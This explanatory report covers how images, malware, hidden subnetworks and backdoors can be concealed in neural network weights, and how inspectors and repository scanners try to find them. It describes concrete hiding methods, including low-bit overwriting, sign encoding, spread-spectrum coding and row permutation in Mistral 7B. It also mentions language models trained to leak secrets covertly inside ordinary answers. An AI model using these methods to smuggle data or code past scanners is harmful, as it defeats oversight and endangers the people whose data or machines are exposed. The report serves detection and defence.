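# Detecting data, programs and secret networks hidden in neural network weights

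## What can be hidden in a model's weights, and what an inspector can know

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a long list of numbers, called its weights or parameters. The weights start as random values. During training, the network makes a guess, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess, and this repeats until the guesses are good. The developer then saves the weights in one or more files, called a checkpoint, and anyone with a copy and some standard software can run the model. The lists have grown very long. *Kimi K3*, a language model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

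Nobody chooses a model's weights individually or can tell what they mean by reading them. A programmer who finds an odd line in ordinary software can ask what it is for, but a single weight in a language model is hard to identify as odd, because almost any value in the usual range looks as plausible as another. This makes a checkpoint a good place to hide things. Researchers have concealed images, malicious programs and entire second networks in models that went on working normally, and they have trained models to misbehave only on a secret cue. Developers who build on other people's models, and regulators who may have to vouch for them, would like to know whether examining the weights can reveal such things, and how far they can trust a clean result.

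### Spare bits

Computers usually store a weight as a floating-point number, which is scientific notation in binary. The 32-bit version, FP32, has three fields. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give the exponent (the rough size of the number), and the remaining 23 give the fraction, which fixes the exact value within that size. The formula, as *Embedding Compression via Spherical Coordinates* (2026) states it, is

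x = (−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × (1 + m/2^23)

where s is the sign bit and e and m are the exponent and fraction fields, read as whole numbers.

A weight of 0.02, which is an ordinary size, equals 1.28 × 2^(−6), so its exponent field holds 121. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes the weight by about two billionths, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent raises it to roughly 7 × 10^36, which would wreck the model's output at once.

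The network can tolerate the first kind of change because each of its internal values is a sum over many weights, and tiny errors in many directions mostly cancel. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) compares this to digital photographs, where an uncompressed pixel has one byte each for red, green and blue. The eye cannot tell many of the resulting colours apart, so the low-order bits can store other data without visible effect. Experiments are needed to determine how much data a network can carry before its accuracy suffers.

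The fraction bits' second property, that they already look random, is the more troublesome one for anyone trying to find hidden data. The standard measure of randomness is entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe a value given how often each value occurs. *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) measured it in models stored in BF16, a 16-bit format with a 7-bit fraction. The fraction had an entropy of about 6.97 bits out of a possible 7. The exponent had only 2.7 to 3.3 out of 8, and *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponent values ever occur. Good encryption also produces bits that look random, so hiding encrypted data in the fraction replaces random-looking bits with other random-looking bits. Careless changes to the exponents would stand out.

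BF16 is FP32 with the last 16 fraction bits cut off, which are the bits that affect a weight's value least. Flipping the lowest remaining bit changes a weight by between 0.4% and 0.8%. Hiding data in that bit is still sometimes possible without noticeable harm, but it now risks degrading the model. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the language models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. It found that BF16 took up the most storage, but FP32 appeared in the largest number of models, many of them small. The format with the most room for hidden data is therefore still common.

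Quantisation, which rounds weights to a few permitted levels, goes much further. *QATFactory* (2026) describes MXFP4, a format that stores weights in blocks of 32. Each weight has a 4-bit code and each block shares one 8-bit scale, which averages 4.25 bits per weight. The code has a single fraction bit, and flipping it turns a 2 into a 3, a 4 into a 6, or a 0.5 into a 0, before scaling.

| Format | Bits per weight | Sign / exponent / fraction | Largest relative change from flipping the lowest bit of a non-zero weight of ordinary size |
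|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | about 0.00001% |
| BF16 | 16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | about 0.8% |
| MXFP4 | 4, plus a shared 8-bit scale per 32 weights | 1 / 2 / 1 | 100% (0.5 becomes 0) |

A "4-bit model" can still have spare precision, because not all of its weights are necessarily stored in 4 bits. Kimi K3 comes in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, but a converted version, *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, includes an inventory of its 249,694 weight tensors (arrays of numbers), and 2,398 of them are not 4-bit. The 4-bit tensors all belong to the "routed experts", interchangeable blocks of which the model uses 16 out of 896 for each piece of text. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes the same choice in another model, following OpenAI's gpt-oss, with everything outside the routed experts left in BF16, a 16-bit format. The experts contain most of the parameters, but even a small share of a trillion weights is a lot of weights.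 Low bits are also only the simplest place to look, since whoever controls the training can influence every digit.

### The file around the weights

A model file can be dangerous even if nothing is hidden in its weights. The usual cause is pickle, the standard way to save objects in the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. The instructions can call functions on the user's machine, including the one that runs system commands. Python's developers warn in its documentation that the pickle module "is not secure" and that malicious pickle data can run arbitrary code.

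*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls pickle a code-based format and contrasts it with data-based formats, which allow only content of a fixed, declared form. The best known data-based format is safetensors. According to Hugging Face's technical description, *Crate safetensors*, a file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each tensor, and may include a free-text field. The rest of the file is raw numbers. This part must not contain gaps, which prevents anyone from building a file that is valid in two formats at once.

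In 2023 three organisations that relied on safetensors paid for an outside security audit. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. But the auditors' report, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), lists such a weakness in the tool for converting older PyTorch files. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), safetensors is now the default format on the company's site. Pickle is still in use, however. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%).

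So a safetensors file is safe to open, but the format doesn't restrict the values of the weights. The library doesn't check them, and even accepts infinities. A message hidden in the weights' fraction bits breaks no rule of the format, and a scanner that looks for dangerous pickle instructions isn't designed to find it. Finding it takes a weight audit, which means examining the weights themselves, with or without running the model, to decide whether something is hidden there.

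### Four kinds of hidden content

The simplest kind of hidden content is stored data. *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* (2026) starts from a plausible case in which an insider on a shared medical platform is allowed to train models on patients' scans and export the finished models, but not the scans. The insider therefore hides the scans inside a model and exports it. The scans are called the payload, and the ordinary-looking model is called the carrier.

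A payload can also be a program file, such as a piece of malware. Running an image classifier with a virus in its weights does not run the virus, because the processor multiplies and adds the weights and never treats them as instructions. Separate code must first collect the bytes, put them back in order and start the program. That code might arrive in a pickle file or in some other program on the machine. It is ordinary software, so ordinary security tools have some chance of catching it. Criminals have long hidden malware in pictures in this way. *Stegomalware* (Chaganti, Ravi and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the practice, mentions the LokiBot malware, whose operators hid code in a PNG image to get it past email filters.

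The third kind, a hidden subnetwork, is a second working network that uses the carrier's own weights. It appears only when someone selects or rearranges those weights according to a secret key, the information needed to recover or switch on hidden content. For example, a model that sorts photographs of birds might contain a face recogniser that ordinary use never activates.

A backdoor, by contrast, needs no extractor, so there is none to catch. It is a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, appears during normal use of the model. Running the model on that input carries out the behaviour, so anyone who can get the trigger into the input can set it off.

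Some cases don't fit neatly into one of these kinds. For example, *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) studies language models trained to leak a four-character secret by hiding it in ordinary-looking answers. The secrets in the tests were new to the models, so the weights encoded how to leak a secret but not the test secrets themselves. This is closer to a backdoor than to stored data, although the output contains a hidden message.

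Bytes stored in a model's weights may disturb the weights' statistics without changing the model's behaviour. A backdoor is part of what the network computes, and its weights can be statistically unremarkable. An inspector, meaning anyone who examines a model for hidden content, may therefore run a good test for one and find nothing without having tested for the other.

### Sender, receiver and inspector

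Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent to conceal that the message exists. It differs from cryptography, which makes a message unreadable to outsiders but lets them see that there is one. People often combine the two by encrypting the message before hiding it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes the standard structure, in which an encoding algorithm takes a secret message, and optionally a key, and produces an innocent-looking "cover object". A decoding algorithm then recovers the message from that object.

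When content is hidden in weights, the sender is whoever alters or trains the carrier model, and the receiver is whoever later extracts the content. They may be the same person, such as an insider who exports a model at work and decodes it at home. The inspector sees the model on its way from sender to receiver and must decide whether it hides anything. Statistical testing for hidden data is called steganalysis. From here on, the inspector normally has white-box access, meaning access to all the weights and not just the model's inputs and outputs, but what else the inspector has varies.

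Inspection is easiest when the inspector has a reference copy, a trusted earlier version of the same model. If the suspect file should be identical to it, the inspector only has to compare their cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the whole file, and in practice it will differ if a single bit has changed. Wang and colleagues used hashes to find that 1.18 million of 5.69 million model files on Hugging Face were exact duplicates of others.

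Usually, though, the suspect is expected to differ from the reference copy. Most published language models are fine-tuned, meaning that someone trained an existing model further for their own purpose; over 99% of those Wang and colleagues counted were. The inspector can then compute the weight difference, the suspect's weights minus the reference copy's, but legitimate training has also changed the weights. Wang and colleagues found that the bits in which a fine-tuned model differs from its parent lie mostly in the lower part of the fraction, which is also where the simplest payloads go. Subtraction still removes a great deal of clutter by cancelling whatever the two files share, but for the same reason it cannot reveal anything that was already in the reference copy.

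An inspector with no reference copy may still know the hiding method, though not the key. The better steganographic schemes try to meet Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Knowing the method still helps, because the inspector can make examples with their own keys, study the traces the method leaves, and look for those traces in the suspect model. How reliable this evidence is depends on how well the inspector has guessed the method.

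An inspector is in the worst position when they have only the suspect file, as when someone downloads an original model from an unknown publisher. They can only check whether the weights look like those of clean models in general, and clean models vary. Wang and colleagues compared models from different families and found that the differing bits were spread almost evenly over nearly all positions, so an unrelated model is a poor substitute for the missing reference copy.

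### Detecting, extracting, removing

An inspector can detect hidden content (establish that it is there) without being able to extract it (recover it in usable form). Extraction normally requires the secret key. Detection may be all the inspector needs, since reliable evidence of hidden content is reason enough to reject a model.

Sanitisation alters a model to destroy any payload, whether or not anyone has found one. For example, converting an FP32 model to BF16 wipes out whatever was hidden in the discarded half of each number, but doesn't reveal whether anything was there. This may be enough for a company that only wants a usable model, but it doesn't help an investigator who wants to know whether patients' scans left the building, and it destroys any evidence that they did.

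A test can flag a clean model, which is a false positive, or pass a model with something hidden in it, which is a false negative. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models that the test flags. Most tests give the model a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold the inspector chooses. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives but more false negatives. *Now You (Still) See Me* sets its threshold to give a false-positive rate of 5%.

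A false-positive rate of 5% is respectable in a laboratory, but it produces many false alarms when few models carry anything hidden. Suppose that 100 out of a million public models do, and that the test catches all of them. It would also flag about 50,000 clean models, and somebody would have to investigate every flagged model. Scanners for malicious pickle files already raise many false alarms, although their task is much easier. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%). Their own scanner had a false-positive rate of 0.7% on a test set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, and missed none of the malicious ones.

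False negatives are harder to count than false positives. Researchers plant content themselves and measure how often the test misses it, so the rate they get covers only the hiding methods they tried. Nobody knows the true rate for models in circulation, because a model whose payload every test has missed is recorded as clean.

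## What has been found in public model repositories

Researchers and security companies have searched public model repositories for malicious uploads several times since 2024 and confirmed a few hundred, nearly all on Hugging Face. In the cases they describe, the malicious code was in the instructions or scripts that came with the model. No one appears to have publicly reported recovering a payload from the weights of a model in circulation, but none of these searches included tests for data hidden in the weights, so they could not have found one.

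### Large scans

A static scanner reads a model file's instructions without running them. A dynamic scanner loads the model on an isolated machine and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.

In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) used the dynamic method on 12,973 model files. Their tracer flagged 86. They checked the traces by hand and found that 72 of these files were harmless and had opened a network connection to the machine they were running on, then closed it. The other 14 were malicious. Nine connected to an outside computer, three opened a web browser, one listed the files in a folder and one printed "pwnd!".

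Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, ran the largest scan, a static one, using their own tool for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The tool turned suspicious instructions back into readable code and traced how data moved through them, for example from a function that reads the user's login name to one that sends data over the network. They found 91 malicious models. In 76 the malicious code was in pickle or a related format, and in 15 it was in a "Lambda layer", a Keras software feature that lets a model's author insert an arbitrary function. They also found nine malicious scripts among 176,386 datasets, including one that stole passwords from the Chrome browser.

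Two dynamic scans followed in 2026. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) covers PyTorch and Keras files from repositories last updated in 2025. Its tool flagged 23 files, and manual inspection confirmed all of them. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, went further by running the models after loading them. Of the 41 malicious models they found, 19 did nothing until they were run. All 41 were on Hugging Face. They found none among the 30,000 models they scanned from ModelScope and the 10,000 from Kaggle, two other sharing sites.

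| Scan | Examined | Method | Confirmed malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues | 12,973 files | Dynamic (loading) | 14 | 1 in 930 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 repositories | Static | 91 | 1 in 7,800 |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* | 77,974 files | Dynamic (loading) | 23 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Ali and Case, March to May 2026 | 145,000 models | Dynamic (loading and running) | 41 | 1 in 3,500 |
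| Ali and Case, to August 2026 | 224,164 models | Dynamic (loading and running) | 105 | 1 in 2,100 |

The last column is not evidence of a trend, because each team chose its files differently. For example, Zhao and colleagues' total includes 133,058 repositories with no model in them, while *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* covers only file types that can carry code.

Static scanners are fast, but they raise many false alarms. Ali and Case ran four of them on 10,000 models. Together they flagged 565, of which only 8 were malicious. Ali and Case's own scanner had no false positives on a separate set of 252 harmless models, but it caught only 5 of the 8 malicious ones. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their payload could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing else with it.

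### Tests and real attacks

The security company JFrog found about 100 models on Hugging Face with payloads that run code. According to JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, most such payloads are demonstrations by researchers or bug-bounty hunters that they can run code, for example by opening the calculator. JFrog put the number of "truly malicious" models at 10, as *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* reports.

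Even the serious cases can be hard to interpret. One PyTorch model, goober2, opened a reverse shell, meaning that it connected the victim's machine to an outside computer and let whoever controlled that computer run commands. That computer's address belonged to a South Korean research network, so the uploader may have been a researcher too. JFrog then found the same payload, with other addresses, in models from an account called star23. One of them had a notice warning people not to download it. JFrog connected a decoy machine full of fake secrets to the attacker's server, but nobody sent a command, and the connection ended after a day.

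This payload appears repeatedly in the scans. Zhao and colleagues found ten malicious models from star23, and the script that Casey and colleagues found in nine files is nearly identical to the one JFrog published. The studies probably counted some of the same files, so adding their totals would overstate the number of malicious models.

In January 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, reported two more models with reverse shells. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either model. ReversingLabs thought these also looked like tests of a method. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and changed the scanner.

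Some of the 2026 cases look more like ordinary crime. In May, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter* (2026) described a repository that posed as an OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. It had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face took it down. A script in the repository fetched and ran a program that steals passwords from Windows computers. The security company Rapid7 also found PyTorch files that downloaded remote-control malware when someone loaded them.

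Some attackers make little effort to disguise their uploads. Ali's *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes an upload labeled as a version of Qwen2, a language model from China. The file was 10.2 kilobytes, while the real weights would have taken up about 300 megabytes, so checking the file size would have been enough to catch it. None of the site's scanners flagged it, and it was downloaded 108 times in three days.

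### Code outside the weights

None of these attacks used the values of the weights, though file names can suggest otherwise. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes suspect files called lora_weights.bin and pytorch_lora_weights.bin, but the harmful part was pickle code that collected information about the computer and sent it to outside servers. Hugging Face had marked the repository as unsafe, but people could still download it. Some attackers have used no model at all. One group used Hugging Face to host malicious Android apps, according to TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* (2026).

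Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, say that real attacks so far have "typically" hidden their payloads in code and data separate from the weights, but they name no exceptions. Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *GrayShield*, don't name a real case of a payload in weights either, although one would have supported their argument that such payloads are a serious threat. They cite the 14 files that Casey and colleagues confirmed and a malicious software package from 2022, but both involve ordinary code.

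The scanners would miss such a payload because they look for calls to suspicious functions. Hugging Face's PickleScan lists the functions that a pickle file would call and compares them with a blacklist. It can detect a reverse shell this way, because a reverse shell has to call functions that open a connection and start a command line. The method is crude even for this purpose. Zhao and colleagues counted 3,775 uses in model files of getattr, a common Python function that scanners treat as dangerous, and none was malicious.

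Weights contain no function calls, so scanners that look for such calls miss a payload hidden there. Hugging Face also runs an antivirus program, but antivirus programs mostly look for known sequences of bytes, and a payload spread over the low bits of many weights no longer forms one. *EvilModel* (2021), an early laboratory demonstration, reports that a model with malware in its weights can pass antivirus scans because its structure is unchanged. Dynamic scanning doesn't help either, because the model makes the same system calls as a clean one until other code extracts the payload.

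### What safetensors fixes

Casey and colleagues found that 59% of 22,834 model files in popular repositories were in formats they considered unsafe, which meant every format except safetensors. That figure may be too high, because Zhao and colleagues consider two of those formats, ONNX and NumPy's own, safe from code injection. But they seem to have been wrong about NumPy, whose files can contain pickled objects. Ali and Case later found four malicious NumPy files. All 41 malicious models in Ali and Case's first scan were in pickle or in formats that can contain it, and none was in safetensors.

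The move to safetensors closes the route that most of the known attacks have taken. But a safetensors file can't store a model's architecture or training state, as Casey and colleagues point out, so this information often comes in other files in the same repository, some of which may be programs. The fake OpenAI release did its damage through a separate script, which would have worked just as well beside a safetensors file. Older files also need to be converted to safetensors, and HiddenLayer has demonstrated an attack on safetensors that starts from a malicious PyTorch model, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*.

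A program hidden in the weights needs extraction code on the victim's machine, and safetensors removes the most convenient place to put that code. But someone can still smuggle out stolen data in the weights of a valid safetensors file.

### Is hiding a payload worth the trouble?

When the *EvilModel* experiment became public, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik agreed that antivirus software would struggle to find such malware, but "only because nobody is looking in there", according to Slashdot's *Researchers Hid Malware Inside An AI's 'Neurons' And It Worked Scarily Well*. He doubted that attackers would need to hide malware this way, because they must already be able to run code on the victim's machine to extract it. Extracting it might also expose them.

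The incidents so far support him. The script in the fake OpenAI release and the files that Rapid7 found simply downloaded their malware from the internet.

Wood and Stringer argue that extraction code can look harmless. It reads and rearranges arrays of numbers, as a lot of machine-learning code does, and contains none of the malware, so it may pass a scanner that would have caught the payload. LokiBot is a precedent, as its operators also needed separate code to extract their malware from a picture. Hiding the payload in the model would also let the attacker avoid a suspicious download.

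This is a fair reply, but it only covers the period before the payload runs. Once extracted, the malware has to open files or connections like any other malware, and a dynamic scanner can detect this if it happens during the scan. Wood and Stringer also don't explain how the extraction code would come to run. Olejnik's objection therefore still seems right for most criminals, who have easier options. It doesn't apply to an insider who smuggles data out in a model, because that person doesn't need to run anything on someone else's computer.

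### What the counts leave out

The scans probably undercount even ordinary malicious code. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* excludes files over 16 gibibytes and another 10,815 that needed extra software to load. Ali and Case set a limit of 5 gigabytes per file. They also acknowledge that a payload that waits for a particular input or date may not activate during the scan.

Casey and colleagues checked for missed cases by manually examining a random sample of 383 models, and found nothing malicious. But if 30 of the roughly 13,000 files were malicious, about twice the number they confirmed, a sample of that size would still contain none of them about 40% of the time.

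There isn't even a rough estimate of how many public models have payloads hidden in their weights. Foundjem and colleagues note that public repositories distribute checkpoints without inspecting the weight tensors. The scans described here looked for dangerous instructions and behaviour, so they would have reported no hidden payloads even if Hugging Face contained thousands.

The incident reports are slightly more informative, because malware has to run eventually, and investigators who catch it can sometimes work out where it came from. If criminals were regularly hiding programs in weights, someone would probably have traced an infection back to a model by now. This reasoning doesn't apply to stolen data hidden in weights, because it causes no infection to trace.

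## Experiments that stored data and program files in weights

No one has yet found a payload hidden in the weights of a model in a public repository, so the evidence that such storage works comes from laboratory experiments. Since 2017, researchers have hidden photographs, documents and malware in models and recovered them, often with almost no loss in the models' accuracy. Their methods leave different traces for an inspector to look for. Some overwrite the least significant bits of each weight, others slightly change the values of many weights, and one from 2026 changes only the order of the weights.

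### Overwritten low-order bits

The earliest of these experiments tested how much training data could be stolen through a published model. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017), Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov imagined a company that trains a model on private data using someone else's code. The code cannot contact its author, but the author can download the model once the company publishes it. The researchers compressed and encrypted part of the training data and wrote it into the low bits of the finished weights.

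Each weight had 32 bits, and in most of their models Song and colleagues could overwrite about 20 of them before accuracy fell noticeably. An image classifier with 460,000 weights held 8.3 million bits of hidden data (about 1 megabyte) and lost 0.14 percentage points of accuracy. The largest payload was 57.2 million bits (about 7 megabytes), hidden in a text classifier with 2.6 million weights. This classifier was a simple linear model, not a neural network. The payload could hold 70% of the classifier's training documents, and accuracy changed by at most 0.11 points. Song and colleagues reported no antivirus scan, which would have made little sense because the hidden data was text and photographs.

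*StegoNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) hid 16 malware samples in 13 image classifiers, using several methods. With the low-bit method, hiding a 12.75-megabyte sample in ResNet-50, a 96-megabyte model, lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 74.7%, a change within the random variation of the tests. But the method failed on compressed models. Hiding only 0.36 megabytes in a version of MobileNet with 8-bit weights lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 0.2%.

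*EvilModel* (2021) put 36.9 megabytes of malware into a 178-megabyte copy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and accuracy fell by no more than 1%. None of the dozens of antivirus programs on the website VirusTotal flagged the model. In *EvilModel 2.0*, the same team (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) built 550 more models from ten image classifiers and 19 malware samples, and compared the effects of overwriting two and three of the four bytes in a 32-bit weight.

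| Carrier | Carrier size | Payload | Original accuracy | Two bytes overwritten | Three bytes overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 548 MB | 19.9 MB | 74.2% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 98 MB | 19.9 MB | 76.1% | 76.1% | 63.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 45 MB | 19.9 MB | 69.8% | 69.7% | 37.6% |
| MobileNet | 13.6 MB | 5.35 MB | 71.9% | 71.9% | 12.0% |
| SqueezeNet | 4.7 MB | 2.3 MB | 58.2% | 58.2% | 2.6% |

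The two-byte version barely affected any of the ten models, even SqueezeNet, where the payload made up 48.5% of the file. The three-byte version did well only when the carrier was much larger than the payload, because changing a third byte can move each weight much further. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a weight of −0.01176 stays between −0.01172 and −0.01178 if the last two bytes change, but can range from −0.0078 to −0.031 if the last three do.

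MobileNet's results in the two studies show how much the number format matters. The 32-bit version carried 5.35 megabytes without harm, while 0.36 megabytes ruined the 8-bit version. Liu and colleagues' SqueezeNet result is harder to explain, because 0.36 megabytes ruined that model too, although its file size works out at about four bytes per weight, the same as in *EvilModel 2.0*. The two teams' low-bit methods may have changed different numbers of bits.

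Two later studies set aside the malware scenario and measured how many low bits of a model's weights can be overwritten without much loss of performance. Both used models trained to sort malware into ten families. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) tested three kinds of neural network, including a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Each had a clear threshold beyond which performance rapidly got worse. *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (Agrawal, Jou and colleagues, 2023) tested ten kinds of model and found that more than half the bits of each weight were expendable in all of them. The space for hidden data ranged from 7 kilobytes in a logistic regression, a very small statistical model, to 44.7 megabytes in the image classifier InceptionV3.

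The networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards. A language model with 7 billion 32-bit weights takes up 28 gigabytes. One low bit from each weight provides 7 billion bits, or 875 megabytes, enough for a large collection of documents or many copies of every malware sample in these studies.

Hiding that much data is harder in shorter number formats. BF16 leaves out the two bytes that Wang and colleagues could overwrite freely, so they recommended that developers switch to shorter formats.

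### Values changed across many weights

Song and colleagues pointed out that anyone who suspects a payload in the low bits can easily erase it by overwriting those bits with random noise. Their other methods put the data in parts of the weights that affect how well the model works.

Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. Song and colleagues also trained the weights to follow the payload. In one version, the weights rose and fell with the brightness of the pixels in a set of photographs. A classifier that guessed people's gender from their faces stored 300 photographs this way and lost only 0.08 points of accuracy. The recovered pictures were recognisable but inexact, with an average brightness error of 16.6 on a scale from 0 to 255.

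Another version used only whether each weight was positive or negative. It held fewer pictures, because each weight stored only one bit, but they could be almost perfect. A second gender classifier stored 25 photographs with an average error of 0.15 and no loss of accuracy. On the harder task of recognising individual people, the same method reduced accuracy by 2.6 points.

Both versions changed the distribution of the weights. Song and colleagues plotted the weights in one layer and could see the difference from a normally trained network. But they warned that an inspector would need to know what the distribution normally looks like for that model.

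They also tried a method that didn't change the training code. They added artificial examples to the training data, with labels that encoded the payload, and the model memorised them. Anyone who knows those examples can recover the data by running them through the model and reading its outputs, without access to the weights. A gender classifier stored 17 faces this way and lost half a point of accuracy, and the distribution of its weights looked normal. This is a problem for inspectors because the model learned the payload by the same process as everything else it learned.

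Compressed models have few bits to spare, so Liu and colleagues needed alternatives to storing payloads in the low bits. In one method, they fixed some weights at values taken from the payload and trained the others around them. The 0.36-megabyte sample that had ruined the accuracy of the 8-bit MobileNet then left it at 71.2%, slightly above the original. This method worked for payloads up to about 15% of the model's size. In another, they looked for weights whose values already nearly matched pieces of the payload, so that they had less to change.

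Their sign method took this further by looking for weights whose signs already matched the payload's bits. Wood and Stringer note that this can be done without changing any weights. The extraction code then needs a list of positions, which is different for every payload. For a model with 61 million weights, such as AlexNet, each position takes about 26 bits, so the list is far longer than the payload. It seems more accurate to say that the payload is in the list than in the weights. An audit of the weights would find nothing because they haven't changed, but the sender has to get a large and unusual file to the receiver by some other route.

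MaleficNet, from 2022, was built to withstand later changes to the model. According to Wood and Stringer, it uses spread-spectrum coding, a radio technique that spreads each bit of a message thinly over a wide signal. In a neural network, each bit of the payload becomes a faint pattern across many weights. Someone who knows the pattern can add up its effects. The sum grows in proportion to the number of weights, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number, so a pattern too weak to see in any one weight can become clear over many. MaleficNet also adds error-correcting codes, which store extra information so the receiver can repair some wrong bits. Its payloads were real malware samples, from a few kilobytes to several megabytes.

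### A changed order of rows and columns

A payload doesn't have to change the values of the weights at all. A layer's weights form a table of numbers, or matrix, and the order of its rows can carry a message in the same way as the order of books on a shelf. Three different rows can stand in six orders, which is enough to encode any two-bit message. In general, n distinct rows have n! (n factorial) possible orders and can hold

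log₂(n!) bits, rounded down.

Reordering the rows at random would normally break a network, but the sender can rearrange the neighbouring weights to match, so that the network computes the same thing as before. Wood and Stringer applied this to language models. In Mistral 7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, they count 32 layers with 14,336 interchangeable units each, and one further set of 4,096 that must have the same order throughout the model. The capacity is therefore

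32 × log₂(14,336!) + log₂(4,096!) ≈ 5.7 million bits,

or about 714 kilobytes. This is roughly 1,200 times less than one low bit per weight would give, but it would still have been enough for 11 of the 19 malware samples in *EvilModel 2.0*. Models with many experts have more room, because each expert can have its own order. By the same count, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B could hold 16.7 megabytes, more than Llama 3.1 405B, which has over three times as many weights.

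To check the calculation, Wood and Stringer filled Mistral 7B to capacity with an animated picture, saved the model as a safetensors file, and recovered the picture perfectly. They then compared the altered model with the original on 500 sentences from Wikipedia. The two models gave the same most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) at 98.7% of positions. An ordinary 8-bit version of Mistral matched the original at 98.4%. But the 8-bit version was closer to the original on a measure that compares all the probabilities, not just the top choice.

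The small differences arise because a computer rounds its intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When Wood and Stringer repeated the comparison on a smaller model, TinyLlama, with 32-bit arithmetic, the top choices agreed at 100.00% of positions.

The altered matrices contain the same numbers as before, so a histogram of the weights, or any other test that ignores their order, gives the same result. Wood and Stringer acknowledge that the change is obvious to an inspector who has a reference copy. Without one, the inspector has to decide whether the order of the weights looks suspicious, and training puts them in no particular order.

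### What fine-tuning and compression destroy

People often modify the models they download, and this can damage a payload by accident. Liu and colleagues hid a malware sample called Kovter in AlexNet, fine-tuned the model to different extents, and counted how many of the payload's bits had changed.

| Method | Only the output layer fine-tuned | All fully connected layers fine-tuned | Whole network fine-tuned |
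|---|---|---|---|
| Low bits overwritten | 8.3% | 43.8% | 50.2% |
| Some weights fixed at payload values | 0% | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Weights matched to the payload by value | 0% | 8.6% | 35.5% |
| Weights matched by sign | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A 50% bit error rate destroys the payload, because random guessing would do as well. Kovter is about 3 million bits long, and a program with thousands of wrong bits is unlikely to run, so even the lightest fine-tuning would have ruined the low-bit version unless the sender had added error correction. Signs survived because fine-tuning makes small adjustments, and a weight has to pass through zero to change sign. The result for signs comes from one malware sample and two versions of one network, so it doesn't show that signs always survive.

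Quantising a model removes low-bit payloads more thoroughly. Pruning, which removes weights that contribute little or sets them to zero, destroys whatever data those weights carried. Wood and Stringer's ordering method survives neither, because its receiver decodes the message by comparing the contents of rows, and altering those contents can scramble the result. They say MaleficNet withstands fine-tuning and pruning better than their own method but changes what the network computes.

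Randomly reordering the rows and columns also defeats storage that depends on each weight's position, including low-bit payloads and MaleficNet's. Defenders can therefore use reordering too, and it is one of the main methods for removing undetected payloads.

How much this fragility matters depends on the sender's purpose. Someone who spreads malware through a public repository can't control what users do with the model, and many will download a quantised version. Wood and Stringer assume that the victim uses the file unchanged. An insider who exports a model to steal data can often keep the file unchanged until they have extracted the payload, so a fragile method may be good enough.

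### Weaknesses of the experiments

Passing an antivirus scan, the most quoted result of these experiments, is weak evidence that a payload is well hidden. Liu and colleagues submitted six malware samples to MetaDefender, which scans files with 37 antivirus engines. Between 62% and 92% of the engines recognised each sample in its ordinary form. At most 14% did when the same samples were hidden in pictures, an old technique, and at most one engine did when they were hidden in the low bits of SqueezeNet, a neural network. Most of the drop therefore came from hiding the malware at all, since pictures worked nearly as well as the network.

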